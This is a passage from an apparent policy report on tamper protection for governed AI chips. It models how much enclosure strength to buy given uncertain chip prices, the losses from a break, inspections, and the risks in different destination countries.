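| Older chips get more expensive | Buyers cannot get newer ungoverned chips | There is a worldwide shortage |
| Chinese chipmakers pay less for high-bandwidth memory | Domestic output is about to grow | Demand for AI chips has fallen |
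| Beijing approves more H200 imports | Demand for smuggled chips will fall | The approved chips may go to data centres abroad |

A mark-up is more informative than a resale price, because a worldwide shortage raises both the resale price and the original price. But mark-ups on single deals vary too much to show a trend. Waiting times are useful because a sold-out maker may keep its list price unchanged while the queue grows or shrinks.

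If all the routes become more expensive at once, that suggests a shared shock. The benchmark then rises even though the cheapest route stays the same, so a designer who watched only for switches between routes would miss the increase.

The smaller the gap between the costs of the two cheapest sufficient routes, the more closely those costs need watching. With the volatilities in the example above, random changes move the ratio of the two costs by about 30% in a typical year. If the second route costs 30% more than the first, there is roughly a one in six chance that random changes alone will make it cheaper a year later. If it costs twice as much, the chance is less than 1%, and only a trend or a sudden change in the rules is likely to make it cheaper that soon.

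## Choosing a level of protection under uncertainty

A forecast gives the designer a range of unlocking values, but each chip leaves the factory with one enclosure. Excess protection wastes money on every chip until the manufacturer can correct it in the next generation, about two years later. But nobody can strengthen a weak enclosure once the chip is sold, and a method that unlocks one chip may unlock the whole fleet.

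Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 governed chips, and a stronger enclosure adds $1,200 to the cost of each, or $120 million in total. If the chips turn out to need the stronger enclosure and don't have it, the resulting break costs $1 billion. The stronger enclosure is therefore worth buying whenever the chance of needing it is above 12%.

### Four rules on three price paths

In the five-year example, unlocking a new chip is worth $22,366 if the benchmark halves from year 3, $27,731 if it keeps falling by 30% a year, and $49,193 if it triples from year 3. Suppose the forecast probabilities of these paths are 30%, 50% and 20%. These probabilities and all the designer's costs below are invented, and the comparison of rules is original to this report.

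The designer could choose the level of protection in four ways:

- match today's benchmark, assuming that its current trend continues
- cover the worst case in the forecast
- cover a chosen percentile, such as 80% of the forecast outcomes
- minimise the cost of protection plus the expected loss from a break

The table shows the tampering cost per chip that each of the first three rules requires, along with the average of the three values, which a designer might be tempted to use. Protection holds if tampering with a chip costs slightly more than unlocking it is worth.

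| Rule | Required tampering cost | Benchmark halves (30%) | Keeps falling (50%) | Triples (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's benchmark and trend | $27,731 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 80th percentile | $27,731 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Average | $30,414 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Worst case | $49,193 | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Designing for the average does not help here. It requires more protection than designing for the current trend, but it still fails on the same path, where it falls $18,779 short of what is needed.

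The percentile rule is easy to explain and needs no estimate of the loss, but small changes in the forecast can greatly change the level of protection it sets. If the chance of tripling rose from 20% to 21% and the chance of a continued fall dropped to 49%, the 80th percentile would jump from $27,731 to $49,193. The worst-case rule depends on which cases the forecaster included. Adding a fourth path, in which the benchmark rises fivefold, would raise the required protection further even if that path had a probability of one in a thousand.

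The fourth rule takes account of how likely each path is and what a break would cost. The designer chooses the tampering cost R that minimises

k(R) + Pr(V > R) × H / N

Here k(R) is the cost the protection adds to each chip, V is the unlocking value, H is the loss from a break, and N is the number of chips that share the design. If H is $1 billion and N is 100,000, a break that was certain to happen would cost $10,000 per chip.

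| Tampering cost | Added cost per chip | Chance of a break | Expected loss per chip | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $0 | 100% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $22,366 | $300 | 70% | $7,000 | $7,300 |
| $27,731 | $600 | 20% | $2,000 | $2,600 |
| $30,414 | $700 | 20% | $2,000 | $2,700 |
| $49,193 | $1,800 | 0% | $0 | $1,800 |

The strongest protection has the lowest total cost. Moving to it from the $27,731 level costs an extra $1,200 per chip and removes a 20% chance of losing $1 billion, which is worth up to $200 million, or $2,000 per chip. If the move cost more than $2,000 per chip, the designer should stay at $27,731 and accept the risk.

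Economists have long treated computer security in a similar way. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) describes a model by Gordon and Loeb in which spending on defence reduces the probability of a successful attack, and the defender chooses the best amount to spend. Attackers in that model don't respond to the defender's choices, but the attacker in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) does. Depending on the system's initial vulnerability, the defender does best to spend enough to deter the attacker completely, to spend less than that, or to spend nothing. Full deterrence is best when the defender's loss is large enough compared with the attacker's gain.

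### How the answer changes

The table shows the most it is worth paying per chip to move from $27,731 to $49,193, for a fleet of 100,000 chips. The stronger enclosure costs an extra $1,200, so it is worth buying only where the figure in the table is above $1,200.

| Chance that the benchmark triples | Loss of $200 million | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $500 | $1,500 |
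| 20% | $400 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 40% | $800 | $4,000 | $12,000 |

The loss is the hardest number to estimate. It should include only the harm that the break adds, because an attacker who cannot unlock chips will still get some compute by other routes. If ungoverned use of the whole fleet would do $2.5 billion of harm, but the attacker could have obtained 60% of that compute elsewhere, the break adds $1 billion of harm.

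The loss therefore also depends on the price path. A break does the most additional harm when the alternatives are scarce, which is also when unlocking is worth the most. Suppose the loss is $300 million if the benchmark halves, $1 billion if it keeps falling and $3 billion if it triples. The move to $49,193 is then worth up to $6,000 per chip. A designer who used $1 billion for every path would put that figure at $2,000.

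The manufacturer pays for the protection, but other people bear most of the loss. If the manufacturer bore only a tenth of a $1 billion loss, it would value the stronger enclosure at $200 per chip and choose the weaker one. A regulator who wants the stronger protection therefore has to require it or pay for it.

The protection needed also depends on how well the attacker can foresee the price path. If an attacker learned of the tripling only when it happened, its chips would be two years old by then, and unlocking each one would be worth $32,193. Protection that cost slightly more than that to defeat would be enough, if that cost never changed. But a government may well know in advance that a route will close, because its own decision may close it.

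Tampering also gets cheaper over time. If its cost fell by 20% a year, a chip that cost $49,193 to tamper with at sale would cost about $31,480 to tamper with two years later, and its protection would then fail on the tripling path. For the protection to hold at every age on that path, tampering would have to cost about $50,300 at sale. The designer should therefore compare the cost of tampering with the cost of the attacker's alternative for each year of the chip's life, and set the requirement by the year with the smallest margin.

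### What stronger protection costs

Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. On a $30,000 chip, these limits are $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. The strongest protection in the example costs $1,800 per chip, which is $300 more than they think regulation alone could justify. A subsidy could cover the difference for a total of $30 million.

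Chip area is probably the smallest expense of hardening against physical attacks. Even if hardening quadrupled the size of each of the 10,000 licence-checking circuits described earlier, together they would take up only about 2% of an H100.

Cooling could cost more. Most research on tamper protection concerns smartcards and other low-power devices, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. The enclosure has to release that heat without giving an attacker access to the chip. If owners had to run their chips 3% slower to keep them cool, a fleet of 100,000 would lose the work of 3,000 chips. At $30,000 each, that is $90 million, or $900 per chip in the fleet.

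An attacker can use repairs to a sealed enclosure as cover for tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest controlled access procedures, which would take more staff time and could keep broken chips out of service for longer.

Accidental disablement becomes a serious problem at scale. If each chip had one false alarm every 20 years, a training run on 16,384 chips would have more than two a day. Meta's run on that many H100s already had about four stoppages a day because of faulty chips or memory.

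Losing the licence keys would be much worse. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the chips would stop working permanently if someone destroyed every copy of these signing keys. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, the owners would lose $3 billion, three times the assumed cost of a break. Even a 1% chance of this would add $300 per chip to the expected cost, so the design calls for encrypted backups in several places. The Chip Security Act does not require anyone to take this risk. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions.

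The harm from delay could outweigh the cost of all the hardware. If stronger protection took an extra year to develop, the stock of legacy chips would be about two and a half times as large at recent growth rates. Small attackers would then have a cheap alternative for longer, so the stronger protection would be wasted on them.

Lost sales are the hardest cost to predict. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that mandatory location tracking could backfire if the goal was to preserve American supremacy in AI. A manufacturer that earned $15,000 per chip would lose $30 million if 2% of 100,000 sales went elsewhere. But protection could also increase sales. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments confident in the mechanisms might have less need to extend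 export controls to more countries.

Manufacturers know most about these costs, but they have an interest in overstating them when they oppose a rule. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia never put in writing the assurances Foster says its representatives gave him. Early outside estimates can be too low. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated the cost of location checks at less than $1 million, but CSET now calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". A designer should therefore test the decision with higher and lower costs of protection, just as with different probabilities.

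### Strength now or the ability to adjust later

The designer can also sell chips with moderate protection and prepare to tighten the other defences if the benchmark jumps. Suppose building in this option costs $300 per chip, and more inspections and faster repairs cost another $2,000 per chip if the benchmark triples. With a 20% chance of tripling, the expected cost is $700 per chip, compared with $1,200 for the stronger enclosure.

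This comparison assumes that tightening the defences always works. If tightening them came too late in a quarter of the cases where the benchmark tripled, the expected loss would rise by $500 per chip and the two options would cost the same. Even if tightening always worked, the stronger enclosure would be cheaper once the chance of tripling exceeded 45%.

Adjusting later is therefore better when a large rise in the benchmark is unlikely, there will be some warning, and the defender can still reach the chips. It is a poor choice against an attacker who foresees the rise or has a program that can unlock every chip at once. It is also a poor choice for chips likely to end up with smugglers, because inspectors will never see them.

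*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies a similar choice for AI software. In its model, the defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses before attackers do and how much on repairing them after an attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search. Depending on the costs, the defender should pay for both, one or neither. Faster repair can shorten a successful attack without making one less likely. The case for repair is weaker for AI chips, because a repair in the model ends the attack, whereas an unlocked chip stays unlocked.

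Some preparations have to happen early, even if nobody uses them for years. CNAS notes that regulators don't have to activate a security feature as soon as the law requires chips to have it. A designer could include tamper sensors, spare signature methods and room for more frequent licences, and leave some inactive. Buyers would have to trust that nobody would activate them without good reason, so this could reduce sales.

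Regulators can also adjust requirements between chip generations. CSET recommends that they first let companies choose how to verify location, then consider mandating particular methods after a testing period. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill as introduced would require location checks within 180 days and phase in stronger protection later. A staged rule lets designers use a newer forecast for each generation, but chips sold early keep the enclosure they came with.

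### Tamper evidence with inspections

Where inspectors have access, a cheap seal may protect chips as well as an expensive enclosure. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid being caught. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend a great deal and don't care about being caught. Tamper evidence can deter attackers in the first two settings.

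Suppose a company owns 10,000 governed chips and considers unlocking 1,000 of them. Unlocking each one is worth $49,193, and the weak protection costs $10,000 per chip to defeat, so the company would gain about $39 million. If inspectors catch it, it loses its licences for the other 9,000 chips, which would have earned $12,000 each, or $108 million in total. A chance of detection above about 36% would therefore make tampering unprofitable, even if the company could keep using the unlocked chips.

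Inspectors who checked five chips at random would have a 41% chance of finding at least one the company had unlocked, provided the seals showed all tampering. If the seals showed only half of it, inspectors would need to check nine. By the cost test alone, this protection falls short by $39,193 per chip. Inspections make up the difference because the company has so much lawful business to lose.

Seals are also quicker to develop. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre chips would take 2 to 10 person-years, and they aim for a version that could be in use within one to three years. They acknowledge that attackers have reportedly defeated some older seals used in arms control, but think it would be hard to secretly defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips.

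Tamper evidence is enough when the purpose is to verify what an owner has done with its chips. A promise about future use needs more, because the owner could openly break the seals and abandon the agreement. Petrie and Aarne want tamper response as well in that case. Tamper evidence also fails if inspections fail, which is why Rehman wants inspections to be random or at short notice.

### Requirements by destination

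The attacker's alternatives and the chance of inspection both depend on where a chip goes, so a single level of protection will be too strong in some places or too weak in others. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* similarly concludes that no one method of checking location works best everywhere, because risks, political boundaries and acceptable costs differ.

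| Where the chip goes | Main risk | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Country with reliable inspections | Owners evade rules secretly | Tamper evidence and random inspections |
| Country where smugglers often obtain chips | The chip reaches a buyer elsewhere | Resistance based on that buyer's alternatives, plus location checks |
| Country that admits no inspectors | Owners tamper openly | High resistance and tamper response, or no sale |

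In the second row, the local buyer's alternatives can be misleading. A company in Malaysia may have little reason to unlock a chip, but if a smuggler is likely to move it to China, the relevant benchmark is the Chinese customer's.

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes rewarding better protection with access to foreign markets. In countries with a higher risk of smuggling, each firm could buy only 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had a "High Security" certificate. Burga wrote the proposal for the country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States has since abandoned, but the approach could work under other export rules. CNAS similarly suggests granting licences for particular regions based on a chip's security features.

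To earn the certificate, a chip would have to be costly to tamper with, for example because the cost of tampering rose in proportion to the number of chips. This would exclude designs that are expensive to defeat the first time but cheap to defeat again across 100,000 chips. The government could revoke the certificate if the protection proved inadequate, but this would affect only later sales. Burga would not use the scheme to justify sales to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the protection.

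A manufacturer may save money by putting the stronger enclosure only on chips sold to high-risk countries, but smugglers will look for the weaker version. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 chips go to high-risk countries. Giving only those chips the stronger enclosure costs $24 million instead of $120 million, which saves $46 million if developing a separate version costs $50 million. If smuggling raises the chance of a break that would cost $1 billion by 4.6 percentage points, the added expected loss cancels that saving. The manufacturer could instead sell the same hardware everywhere and vary the licence period and inspection frequency, which a regulator can change if a chip moves.

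### Would a determined state care about the cost?

The economic test assumes that attackers compare prices, but a government may care more about secrecy or prestige. A secret military programme might unlock chips it already has because buying others would leave a trail. Another government might pay for an attack simply to show that American controls don't work.

Such motives can be included in the calculation if there is a limit to what a state would pay to satisfy them. If a state would pay an extra $15,000 per chip for secrecy, unlocking a new chip on the falling path is worth $42,731 to it instead of $27,731. Prestige can also reduce the reward for tampering. A government willing to leave hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong while it promotes its own industry may prefer expensive domestic chips to unlocked American ones.

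Even a state with unlimited money has a limited number of skilled engineers and specialised laboratories. If an attack takes a team two days per chip, ten teams working every day can unlock about 1,800 chips a year. Unlocking 100,000 would take them almost 55 years, so the state would need hundreds of teams to finish while the chips were still useful.

The objection remains strong where most of the expense is in developing the method. In the earlier example of a $200 million method, a state that pays the development cost for prestige can then unlock each chip for $5,000. Against such a state, the designer should ignore the development cost and require applying the method to each chip to cost more than the benchmark. Even then, the protection will not stop a state that wants only a few unlocked chips and does not care what they cost.

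### If domestic chips become cheap

Cheap domestic chips would give attackers ungoverned compute no matter how well foreign chips were protected. Other routes can have the same effect. In February 2026, before the new limit on renting, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described remote access through cloud services as a path of least resistance for buyers shut out by export controls.

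Protection can still be worthwhile if the alternatives get cheaper later. In the five-year example, the first two years account for 61% of the unlocking value when the benchmark keeps falling, so a chip sold during a shortage needs protection even if the shortage will end. Cheap chips in China may not be available to a criminal group or a company elsewhere. The designer also doesn't know whether domestic chips will become cheap, and in the example, the 20% chance that alternatives become much more expensive makes the strongest protection worth buying.

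Besides denying compute to attackers, governance mechanisms could let states that have agreed to limit AI development prove that they are complying, regardless of the price of chips. This would work only if the agreement also covered domestic chips. Petrie and Aarne think that a small, open-source supervising processor could be added to chips whose makers the other side does not trust, so in principle Chinese chips could carry one.

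Much of the objection still applies to a mechanism intended only to deny compute. Once an attacker can buy all the compute it needs cheaply at home, a break adds little harm, so preventing one is worth little. If the loss from a break fell from $1 billion to $50 million, even protection that reduced the chance of a break from 100% to zero would be worth at most $500 per chip for a fleet of 100,000. The designer of a later generation should then choose weaker protection or leave the mechanism out.
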